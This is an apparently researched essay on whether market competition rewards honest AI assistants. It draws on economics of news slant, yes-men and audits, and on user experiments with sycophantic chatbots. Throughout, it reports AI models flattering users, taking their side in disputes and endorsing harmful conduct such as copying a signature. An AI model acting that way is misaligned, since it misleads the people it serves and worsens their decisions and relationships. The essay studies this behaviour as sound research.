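For example, suppose an assistant costs $15 a month to run, users will accept an honest version only if it is $2 cheaper, and the owners value the good it does at $3 per user. The owners will choose honesty because they value it more than the $2 they give up. They will make the same choice if competition pushes the price of an agreeable assistant down from $25 to $18. They will then charge $16 instead of $23, which still covers the running cost.

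Competition rewards companies for good conduct only if owners care about consequences in proportion to how much the company sells, the cost of good conduct also rises in proportion to sales, and the company can freely change its price. The last condition is the most likely to fail for AI assistants, and it can fail in two ways.

**The company may have to sell at a loss.** If rivals cut the agreeable price to $16, the honest company has to charge $14 for something that costs $15. Wealthy owners might accept that loss for a while, but a company that has to break even can't. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when competition is intense and customers prefer worse conduct, all companies, even nonprofits, converge on the conduct of the least ethical profit-seeking one. As partial support, they cite evidence that nonprofit hospitals facing more for-profit competitors tied managers' pay and jobs more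 closely to financial results. Employees' and investors' preferences for good conduct keep more influence under competition than owners' do, because they lower the cost of good conduct for any company, including the least ethical.

**The price may be fixed.** A company that can't lower its price has to compete on something else, and worse conduct is an obvious choice if customers like it. More competition then makes companies behave worse, and so does a higher fixed price, because each customer is worth more. Free assistants are an example, since their price is fixed at zero. A company can't make up for an unwelcome answer by charging free users less, and the more it earns from showing them advertisements, the more it loses when one leaves. It could still compensate them in other ways, such as with higher usage limits or a better model.

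If customers prefer good conduct, these results reverse, and at a fixed price more competition makes companies behave better. Dewatripont and Tirole cite an experiment by Weber and Zhang (2023) in which buyers would pay more to sellers who stood for the buyers' values, and competition led sellers to spend money supporting their causes. Whether competition helps honest assistants therefore depends on whether users prefer honesty when they choose an assistant.

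The reward for good conduct also depends on whether users can tell the companies apart. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026) changes one assumption in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, so that customers see only the average conduct of an industry. With n companies, each then gets only 1/n of the reward for its own improvement. Suppose six companies sell assistants, and users would pay $6 a month more for assistants they knew to be honest. If one company becomes honest, the average improves by only a sixth as much, so users will pay each of the six companies $1 more. The honest company loses money on the change if its extra costs exceed $1 a month per user.

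Baland and Ferroni find the opposite when customers like bad conduct, because a company that behaves worse shares the benefit with its rivals and so gains little. With AI assistants, companies may have more incentive to flatter users than to be honest with them. Users can tell how pleasant their own assistant is, so a company keeps the full reward for flattery. But they may judge honesty by what they have heard about AI in general, in which case the company shares the reward for honesty with its rivals.

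### Do responsible companies make more money?

Responsible companies are slightly more profitable on average, as we would expect if good conduct paid. *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?* (Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, 2009) pooled 251 results and found an average correlation of 0.13 between social and financial performance, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in financial performance between companies.

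Even this overstates the case, because a correlation doesn't show which came first. Profitable companies can afford more CSR, and Margolis and colleagues found that past profits predicted later social performance at least as well as the reverse. Good managers may also raise both at once. And because companies choose their own CSR, those that do a lot of it tend to be the ones that profit from it, so other companies might not profit from copying them.

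Flammer (2015) avoided most of these problems by studying shareholder votes on CSR proposals that narrowly passed or narrowly failed. Companies on either side of the threshold should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the proposals. Share prices rose when a proposal passed, and the companies later had better financial results, including faster sales growth. This is the strongest evidence here that CSR can pay. However, it applies to proposals that about half of shareholders supported, which are likely to be better for business than most CSR proposals.

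*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Firm Value* (Servaes and Tamayo, 2013) used advertising spending as a measure of how aware customers are of a company. Companies with better records on social responsibility had higher market values if they advertised heavily, while among companies that advertised little, the relationship was negative or too weak to detect. This fits the idea that customers can reward only what they know about, although companies that advertise heavily also differ from others in many other ways.

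They also found that awareness had the opposite effect for companies with a poor earlier reputation. Customers may see sudden good conduct from such a company as insincere. If so, an AI company known for flattery would gain little from advertising its new honesty, at least at first.

### What a seller of honesty would need

**Enough buyers must care.** In Besley and Ghatak's model, ethical companies can survive by selling to a minority of consumers, and in practice they have to. In the UK figures they cite, 83% of consumers intend to act ethically on a regular basis, but about 5% consistently buy ethical products. The model leaves out fixed costs, which matter for AI. If a separate honest version costs $60 million a year to train and test, and each subscriber pays $2.50 a month more than it costs to serve them, the company needs two million subscribers to break even. If it can instead make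 its existing assistant more honest at little cost, it needs far fewer, but it risks annoying customers who liked the old one.

For competition to reward an honest company, buyers have to be able to tell it from its rivals. Otherwise the reward goes to the whole industry. Buyers also need a reasonable chance of noticing if the company stops being honest, or the premium needed to keep it honest will be so large that few will pay it. Advertising can help buyers tell companies apart, but it can't help them notice when a company stops being honest, and dishonest rivals can advertise too.

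**For competition to reward honesty, rivals must be unable to win customers by flattering them.** Better ways of checking would stop a rival from claiming to be honest while flattering its users. But they wouldn't stop a rival that flatters openly, because it isn't hiding anything, and some users prefer a more pleasant product even when it isn't cheaper.

The market for coding assistants comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because a rival that praises broken code will probably lose customers. In the market for relationship advice, a rival can win users by taking their side, so that market is the furthest from meeting the conditions.

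## Do people pay for news and advice that may contradict them?

News and professional advice resemble an honest AI assistant more than coffee or clothing do. The buyer pays for information and benefits if it is accurate, but may dislike hearing it. Sellers also face rivals who can win customers by telling them what they want to hear.

### Two reasons to prefer agreeable news

People tend to read news that fits their politics. Economists have two main explanations, and they have different implications for anyone trying to sell accuracy.

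The first is that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that a reader's satisfaction with a newspaper is

u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

where u is the value of getting any news at all and P is the price. The slant, s, is the gap between the data and the figure the paper conveys, n, while b is the figure the reader already believes. χ is how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ is how much the reader dislikes being contradicted. If the data show d, the most profitable report for readers who share a belief is the weighted average n = (φb + χd)/(φ + χ).

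Suppose unemployment is 6% and readers believe it is 4%. If they dislike slant and contradiction equally, a newspaper will leave them with the impression that unemployment is about 5%, which it can do without printing anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer show how a newspaper could report a rise from 6.1% to 6.3% under the headline "Recession Fears Grow" with a picture of a queue for benefits, or under "Turnaround in Sight" with a picture of a smiling stock-market strategist.

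A second newspaper doesn't help. When all readers share the same belief, both papers slant exactly as much as a single paper would, and competition only lowers the price. When beliefs differ, competition can make slant worse. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly between 4% and 8%, around a long-run average of 6%, and the data again show 6%. A single paper serving everyone would report 6%. Two competing papers would report 4.5% and 7.5%, because they can charge more if they are less alike. Somebody who read both could piece together the facts, but most readers buy only one. (An assistant can adapt to each user separately, so its users don't even have a rival paper's readers to argue with.)

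The second explanation is that readers want only accuracy but can't tell which outlets are accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, show that even a rational reader will then take agreement with her beliefs as a sign of quality. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that unemployment rose last month. She also thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be always right or right only half the time. If it reports a rise, her confidence that it is always right goes up from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%. If it reports a fall, her confidence drops to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. A newspaper that knows unemployment fell therefore has a reason to report a rise.

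That reason is weaker if readers may later learn the truth. In the example, a reader who learns that the paper was right becomes 67% confident in it, while one who learns it was wrong loses all confidence. If readers take reports at face value and the paper cares only about its reputation, it does better to report the fall as long as readers learn the truth at least a third of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias when readers get independent evidence, and they are more hopeful than Mullainathan and Shleifer that competition between outlets reduces bias.

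If the second explanation is right, a company can win customers by proving that it is accurate. If the first is right, customers may believe the proof and buy the agreeable product anyway.

### What readers do when they know news is slanted

Sales figures can't separate the two explanations, because both predict that liberals will read liberal news. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, separated them by changing what readers believed about a single outlet. They recruited about 5,000 people who had voted for Biden or Trump in 2020, and told some about an official estimate that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and cost 1.4 million jobs. The Boston Herald had published one article with both figures and another with only the job losses. Each participant learned about one of the two articles, then decided whether to sign up for a free weekly newsletter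 of the Herald's stories on economic policy. A second experiment did the same with a Republican healthcare plan, where the slanted article left out the figure that favoured Republicans.

| Voters | Direction of slant | Signed up after hearing of the balanced article | Change after hearing of the slanted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden | Left | 18.9% | −2.6 points (not significant) |
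| Trump | Left | 19.1% | −5.2 points |
| Trump | Right | 16.2% | +0.5 points (not significant) |

Sign-ups neither fell in every row, as they should have if readers cared only about accuracy, nor rose in the second and fourth rows, as they should have if readers cared only about confirmation.

The second row is the most worrying for a seller of honesty. Biden voters recognised that the left-slanted newsletter was less accurate, rating its accuracy 0.72 standard deviations lower, but their sign-ups hardly fell, so better information about quality wouldn't have changed much for them. Trump voters look more like Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers. They rated the right-slanted newsletter's accuracy only 0.17 standard deviations lower, against 0.54 for the left-slanted one, so they may not have felt they were giving up much accuracy.

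Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy gets 41% of the weight in readers' decisions and confirmation of their views gets 59%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true split could easily be equal. Among Biden voters without a college degree, confirmation got almost all of the weight.

Signing up for a free newsletter seems to be related to paying for news, though it isn't the same thing. In a smaller check with 298 people, those who signed up for a similar newsletter from The New York Times would pay 26% more for a subscription to the paper. It is also hard to say which way the results would shift for personal advice. Accurate advice about a lease can save thousands of dollars, while accurate political news does little for the reader because one vote rarely matters. But it also hurts more to learn that one is wrong about one's marriage than about the minimum wage.

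An earlier experiment, *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2021), comes closer to selling honesty as a feature. The researchers offered more than 4,100 Biden voters a newsletter with the top three stories about Biden's economic relief plan from MSNBC, a liberal television network. They promised half of the participants that they would check every story and flag inaccuracies. This promise made people expect a more accurate newsletter, but the sign-up rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher than the 49.7% without fact-checking, a difference that could be due to chance.

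The small average hides two opposite reactions. Sign-ups rose by 4.5 points among moderates and fell by 6.2 points among people who called themselves very liberal. The very liberal participants also expected fact-checking to improve accuracy, and they could have ignored the flags, so some of them apparently turned down news they would otherwise have wanted in order to avoid seeing it corrected. (The researchers had not planned this split when they registered the study, so it deserves more caution than the average.)

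When the stories came from the conservative Fox News instead, fact-checking raised sign-ups by 10 percentage points from 34.3%, in a sample of 558. People evidently like accuracy much more when it corrects the other side. A tenant will probably be happier for an assistant to find mistakes in a landlord's letter than in the tenant's own reply. Demand for an honest assistant could therefore look strong in a survey or demonstration but be weak in the conversations where sycophancy is most likely.

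### Advisers who depend on the client's opinion

Unlike a newspaper, which sells the same product to thousands of people, an adviser can learn what a particular client thinks. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows why this knowledge can distort advice even if the client wants the truth.

Suppose a manager asks an employee how long a project will take. The manager has a rough guess, and the employee can find out more by studying the project, but nobody will know the true answer before bonuses are due. The manager can judge the employee's estimate only against his own guess, so he pays more the closer the two are. If the employee doesn't know the guess, his best chance of coming close is to work hard and report what he finds, because both people are estimating the same thing. But suppose he finds that the project will take 16 weeks and then hears that the manager expects 10.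 Reporting 16 would now reduce his bonus, so he moves his estimate towards 10. He also learns that time spent finding out the manager's opinion pays at least as well as time spent studying the project.

The firm can restore honesty by paying a flat salary, but then the employee has less reason to work hard. Prendergast finds that a flat salary can still be the better choice.

On this theory, managers should keep their opinions to themselves until they have heard the advice. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post on the theory, points out that real managers with yes-men usually give their opinions first. It suggests they do this because their own bosses judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them. A simpler possible explanation is that some clients like being agreed with. Users of AI assistants also tend to give their opinion first.

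Flattery seems to help employees' careers. Park, Westphal and Stern's *Set up for a Fall* (2011) cites field studies that link ingratiation to better performance reviews, higher pay and, for managers who flatter a chief executive, recommendations for seats on other companies' boards. Their own study found that chief executives who received more flattery were slower to change a failing strategy.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, replies that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem is in government, where no market corrects it. This is a fair point about firms whose mistakes show up quickly, but it is much weaker where mistakes take longer to appear. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, find that competition for promotion produces yes-men when the supervisor holds a strong opinion and little information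 arrives afterwards. Someone who has already decided to open a café is in much the same position as that supervisor.

A client's power to walk away can distort advice in another way. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an adviser wants the client to choose the best project but prefers any project to none. The adviser may then recommend a project that looks good over a better one that the client is more likely to reject. For instance, a financial adviser might recommend a familiar fund because the client would leave the money in the bank if offered an unfamiliar one. Goodwill doesn't prevent this, because the adviser is already trying to help.

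### When satisfied clients get worse service

Medicine has good data on what happens when clients rate their advisers. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, which cause most coughs and colds, but many patients expect a prescription. Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018) examined 8,437 online consultations for respiratory infections in the United States. Patients gave five stars, the top rating, in 91% of the consultations that ended with an antibiotic, 86% of those that ended with another drug, and 73% of those that ended with no prescription. Some of the antibiotics were surely justified, and the patients who got them may have differed from the rest. Still, this pattern could give doctors who want high ratings a reason to prescribe antibiotics.

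Doctors may nevertheless overestimate how much patients mind being refused. Mangione-Smith and colleagues (1999) questioned parents before and after they took a sick child to a paediatrician. When doctors thought an illness was viral, they still prescribed antibiotics 62% of the time if they believed the parent wanted them, compared with 7% if they didn't. Yet parents who had expected antibiotics and left without them were no less satisfied. Poor communication, such as not explaining the illness, did lower their satisfaction. The study covered only ten doctors, but it suggests that a well-explained "no" may displease people less than advisers fear.

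Who pays for a credit rating can affect the rating. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They originally charged the investors who used the ratings, but later began charging the companies they rated. Moody's switched for corporate bonds in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the second switch. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged the borrowers. Once Standard & Poor's also charged them, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

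This is better evidence about payment than most, because the agency and the product stayed the same while the customer changed. But the borrowers wanted to impress investors and weren't deceived by their own ratings, whereas users who pay for flattery mainly mislead themselves.

### Paying for self-control

So far, people's choices show how much they dislike being contradicted at the time they choose. But someone who knows he gives in to flattery during a bad week might pay in advance for something that helps him stick to what he decides when calmer.

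For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. Some participants could also use the app to set daily limits for social media and other tempting apps. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't immediately override them. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept doing so until the end of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

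Participants would give up $4.20 on average for three more weeks of access to the limits, or about $6 a month. That is a substantial amount for a feature that only stops people from doing something they could do for free. It suggests that users might pay for an assistant that stays honest even when they no longer want it to.

People would probably pay less than $6 for honesty, though. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own goals, which Allcott and colleagues think made the limits more effective. More importantly, people can tell when they have spent hours on their phones, and more than half of the participants in the baseline survey thought they used their phones too much (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026, *Digital addiction*). Someone whose assistant has just praised a bad plan usually thinks the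 plan is good, so they see no reason to pay for a more honest assistant.

The experiment also shows that usage can be a poor measure of what people want. Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would use social media 31% less if they had no problems with self-control. In another field experiment, summarised in *The Cost of Captured Attention*, Timko and Adena built a news app and found that adding game-like features, personalised feeds and tailored notifications roughly doubled its use. A company that judges designs by time spent would keep all of those features and would have little reason to offer the limits. People may still be better off with the product than without it, since Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is small compared with most estimates of what social media is worth to its users.

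A different problem arises when people use a product mainly because others do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed, but they would pay $28 and $10, respectively, to have other students leave with them. Many active users would therefore prefer that the platforms didn't exist, even though they would lose by quitting alone.

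Agreeable assistants mostly don't work like this, because users who switch to an honest one don't miss out on what their friends are doing. Some uses could still become traps. If one partner brings an assistant's supportive verdict to every argument, the other may feel they need a supporter too, and both might be happier if neither had one. The same could happen between colleagues competing for a promotion, if confidence impresses the boss more than accuracy does. In those cases, a person who pays for honesty is worse off if the other buys an agreeable assistant, and can't fix that by buying something else.

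### When clients pay for candour

Many people and companies pay for criticism. Traders pay around $30,000 a year for a Bloomberg terminal, which supplies financial news and data, and a trader who acts on a wrong figure can lose money the same day. Traders would soon leave a service that gave them false good news about their investments, though they surely enjoy good news as much as anyone. Block's argument about markets works in this situation, and Gentzkow and Shapiro also expect little bias here.

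Novelists pay freelance editors to find fault with their manuscripts, often more than $1,000. An editor's advice is harder to check than a share price, but the author expects reviewers and readers to find the same faults later, in public. Experience also seems to increase people's interest in criticism. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2012) found that students in advanced French classes were more interested than beginners in an instructor who would point out their mistakes. Writers can instead pay a vanity press, which will publish almost anything. Both businesses survive, roughly as one would expect if customers differ in how much they value accuracy.

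Companies pay for audits of their accounts even when the law doesn't require them. Benston (1969) found that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside auditors in 1926, several years before US securities law required them. One reason is that lenders reward it. Minnis (2011) found that private US companies with audited accounts paid about 0.69 percentage points less interest on their debt, or $6,900 a year on a loan of $1 million. Companies therefore have a financial reason to accept scrutiny, but few users of personal advice have a third party who rewards them for getting honest advice.

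Audits also fail when the auditor depends on the company it is checking. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors reported many plants as just under the legal limit when they were over it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, these improvements can't all be attributed to independent payment.

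Second opinions are weaker evidence of demand, because insurers often cover much of the cost and some patients are hoping for a doctor who will agree with them. They can still be very useful. Van Such and colleagues (2017) found that, among 286 patients whom other clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic for a diagnosis, the clinic's final diagnosis was clearly different from the original in 21% of cases.

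High stakes make accuracy more valuable, as with a lease or an operation, but only if the client can act on the answer. Huntington's disease is fatal and has no cure. A person whose parent has it has a 50% chance of having inherited it, and an inexpensive genetic test can show whether they did. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms, and that those who haven't been tested make decisions, such as when to retire, as if they were healthy. A user may likewise pay for an honest opinion of a business plan before signing the lease but avoid hearing one afterwards.

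People are therefore most likely to pay for accuracy when errors show up early, when a lot depends on a decision that hasn't been made yet, and when the person paying is not the one being flattered. Employers who buy coding assistants often meet all three conditions, but they can lose the benefit of the third if they choose an assistant by asking employees how much they like it. Similarly, insurers pay for many of the antibiotics that doctors prescribe to please patients, but this hasn't made the doctors' advice honest, because patients still rate the doctors.

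## Do users prefer agreeable assistants once they have tried them?

People ask for truthfulness more often than anything else when they describe the AI assistant they want, but many prefer one that takes their side once they have talked to several and compared them. Whether companies would gain by making assistants even more agreeable is a separate question, and the experiments that seem to disagree about it mostly compared different things.

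### What people say they want

In late 2023, the PRISM project asked 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries to imagine instructing an AI model and write a few sentences about how it should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the answers by the values in them. Truthfulness came up in 49%, although the question hadn't mentioned it. A caring or friendly manner came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

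Most of these people seem to have wanted correct facts, which isn't quite the same as wanting honest advice. They typically wrote "factual" or "accurate", and many wanted the AI to admit when it didn't know something rather than make it up. An assistant can do both and still overpraise a user's business plan. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted honesty separately from truthfulness, and only 9% of people asked for honesty. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with some of the same participants, also treats "honesty and not lying" and "factual truthfulness" as separate wishes. A desire for the truth even if "it hurts" appeared among the small group of 38 people who objected to safety restrictions on AI.

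Those who explained what they meant by truth disagreed. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, others wanted every side of a dispute, and a few wanted unpopular views. A company that sells a "truthful" assistant will therefore disappoint some of the people who asked for one.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 PRISM participants who said how much they valued various qualities in an AI's answers, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Beforehand, they rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average, and that of answers reflecting their own values at 54. When they explained after each conversation why they had preferred their favourite answer, factuality scored 79 and their own values 67, so the difference shrank from about 35 points to 12.

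The method may explain some of that change. About three in five conversations were about values or a controversial topic, and participants could mark a reason as not applicable, which probably removed some low scores. Still, agreement with their own values seems to matter more to people when they are reading an actual answer than when they are filling in a questionnaire.

People also judged factuality partly by appearance. They rated longer answers higher and saw them as more factual, but the density of numbers and names in an answer had almost no relation to how factual it seemed. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that people who said they cared more about a given quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on it. So users who say they want facts do rate answers higher when those answers seem factual to them.

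### What they prefer after a conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the ELEPHANT test, reports the best-known experiments on whether people like sycophancy. The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people chatted for eight rounds with an assistant about a conflict from their own lives. The assistant either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it.

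Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the affirming assistant more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

A friendlier tone didn't make people like the critical replies more. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, half of the replies sounded warm and human, and half sounded like a machine. The style made no significant difference to quality ratings or willingness to return. This is discouraging for a company that hopes to make honesty popular by making it kinder, though sounding warm isn't the same as breaking bad news well.

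In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 participants to each describe a personal situation and have three short conversations about it, each with a different assistant. One assistant supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and offered several perspectives, and one questioned the user's reasoning. The assistants had no labels, and their order varied. When asked which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that supported their views.

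Many people seem to have chosen an assistant for its company rather than its advice. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

In another of the team's experiments, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want in a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, and wanted information about equally from both. Yet when 391 other people talked to an assistant, the sycophantic version did better than the neutral one on understanding and reassurance, and no better on information.

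Although 54.6% of users preferred the most agreeable assistant, a large minority did not. Given the sample size, the true share could be from about 50% to 59%, so close to half of users might prefer one of the two less agreeable assistants. In the market models discussed earlier, a much smaller group can support a separate product.

The third study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), also included an ordinary assistant. It compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model: one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, one that was mildly sycophantic, one that was strongly sycophantic, and the default, which had no added instruction about its manner. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, the accurate persona ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic persona on 8.7%.

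Two hundred people then talked with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On five-point scales, the accurate persona averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The accurate persona also came last for respect.

However, the accurate persona's resistance to false claims did these users little good, because there is no right answer to whether a country should adopt a four-day week. The persona also had instructions to push back directly and skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate a dislike of disagreement from a dislike of how the persona expressed it.

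In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. People who used the accurate persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default, but their final emails were no better. At least for a short complaint about a noisy neighbour, more candid feedback brought no visible benefit that might have won users over.

None of these participants had to give anything up for the assistant they liked, so their answers fall somewhere between stated and revealed preferences.

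### How agreeable assistants already are

Whether people want more agreement depends partly on how much they already get. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts where Reddit users had judged the writer wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

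Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a much larger survey of models, suggests that companies aren't competing to flatter more. It covers 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer chat products as of September 2026. The researchers sent each model the same 60 messages, in which a user described a decision and said which choice they were leaning towards, and counted the arguments for and against that choice in each reply.

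Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this bias has not grown since 2024. The share of supporting arguments has fallen by about 0.2 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero. Models from before 2024 were, if anything, slightly less sycophantic.

This trend applies to decisions such as how much to save or how to divide a sum of money. A model could become more balanced on those decisions but more flattering about a user's marriage, and the count would not include the added flattery. Still, if companies had found that extra agreement won customers, at least some of it would probably show up in these decisions.

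### Do people want still more agreement?

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested demand directly and found none for a more sycophantic chatbot. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then made a final decision. They got no help with some tasks, but for others they spent up to four minutes before deciding with either a chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT or a more sycophantic version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

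The instructions raised the average share of arguments supporting the user's leaning from 62% with the ordinary chatbot to 77% with the more sycophantic one. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one again for a later task. They knew that a few of them would have their choice honored, which makes the choice slightly closer to a real purchase than a survey answer is.

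| | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

The effects of sycophancy are small, and the one on repeat use could be due to chance. But the experiment included almost 9,000 choices about repeat use, so the estimate is precise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 0.1. In tasks like these, a company that made its assistant more sycophantic could expect practically no gain in repeat use.

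The researchers assigned the model at random, and the last column compares GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4o. Users' preference for the newer model was nearly four times as large as their preference for the less sycophantic version. An assistant's general quality may therefore matter more to users than how agreeable it is, within the range tested.

People may not have disliked the extra agreement itself. The more sycophantic chatbot also gave fewer facts and was less likely to give the right answer in tasks that had one. Many of the tasks offered bonuses for good decisions, so participants had a reason to notice when a chatbot was less informative.

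### What agreeable advice does to decisions

If agreeable assistants misled people badly, some users might eventually learn to avoid them. Cheng and colleagues found that, after the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming assistant felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

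These comparisons don't show whether the sycophantic assistant made people more stubborn or the disapproving one made them more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,099 people that points towards the second explanation. Compared with a neutral assistant, a sycophantic one didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The outcomes in the two studies weren't identical, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that part of the harm is missing a chance to hear criticism.

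Harm may also build up slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant in 12 sessions, while the rest went without one. The discussions covered topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

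The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to the sycophantic assistant raising people's standard for feeling understood. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. If they are right, some of the harm fell on the people around the users, who hadn't used the product themselves.

In the economic tasks, by contrast, moderately sycophantic advice seems to have helped. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, because each group moved towards the other. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that sycophantic advice would instead push the two groups further apart.

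Narrowing the gap isn't always an improvement, because people with different attitudes to risk ought to invest differently, and advice that makes their choices more alike could leave them worse off. But where a task had a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot, so at least some of the narrowing reflected better decisions. The more sycophantic chatbot lost most of this benefit, though it did no measurable harm compared with having no advice.

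One explanation is that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose the homeowner whose house is worth $350,000 knows that an assistant always adds $20,000 to please its users. When it answers $370,000, the owner subtracts $20,000 and gets the right value. If a new version adds $40,000 and the owner still subtracts only $20,000, the owner's estimate is $20,000 too high. This explanation fits the finding that extra sycophancy weakened the benefit. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their original leaning than less frequent users, though frequent users may differ in other ways.

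In experiments on political opinions, the ordinary level of sycophancy also seems less harmful than the exaggerated kind, at least after one conversation. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a set of experiments in which people discussed gun control and other issues with a default, a validating or a questioning chatbot, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the default chatbots had no effect on people's attitudes, while the specially instructed ones sometimes did.

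### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the comparisons are set side by side.

| Experiment | Topic | Assistants compared | Which users favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Affirming or disapproving | Affirming |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | Sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Accurate and direct, or default | Default |
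| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Default or sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Ordinary or more sycophantic | Ordinary, slightly |

Users liked assistants less when they were less agreeable than usual (the first three rows), but didn't like them any better when they were more agreeable than usual (the last two). The affirming assistant in the first row's live chats counts as usual because it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

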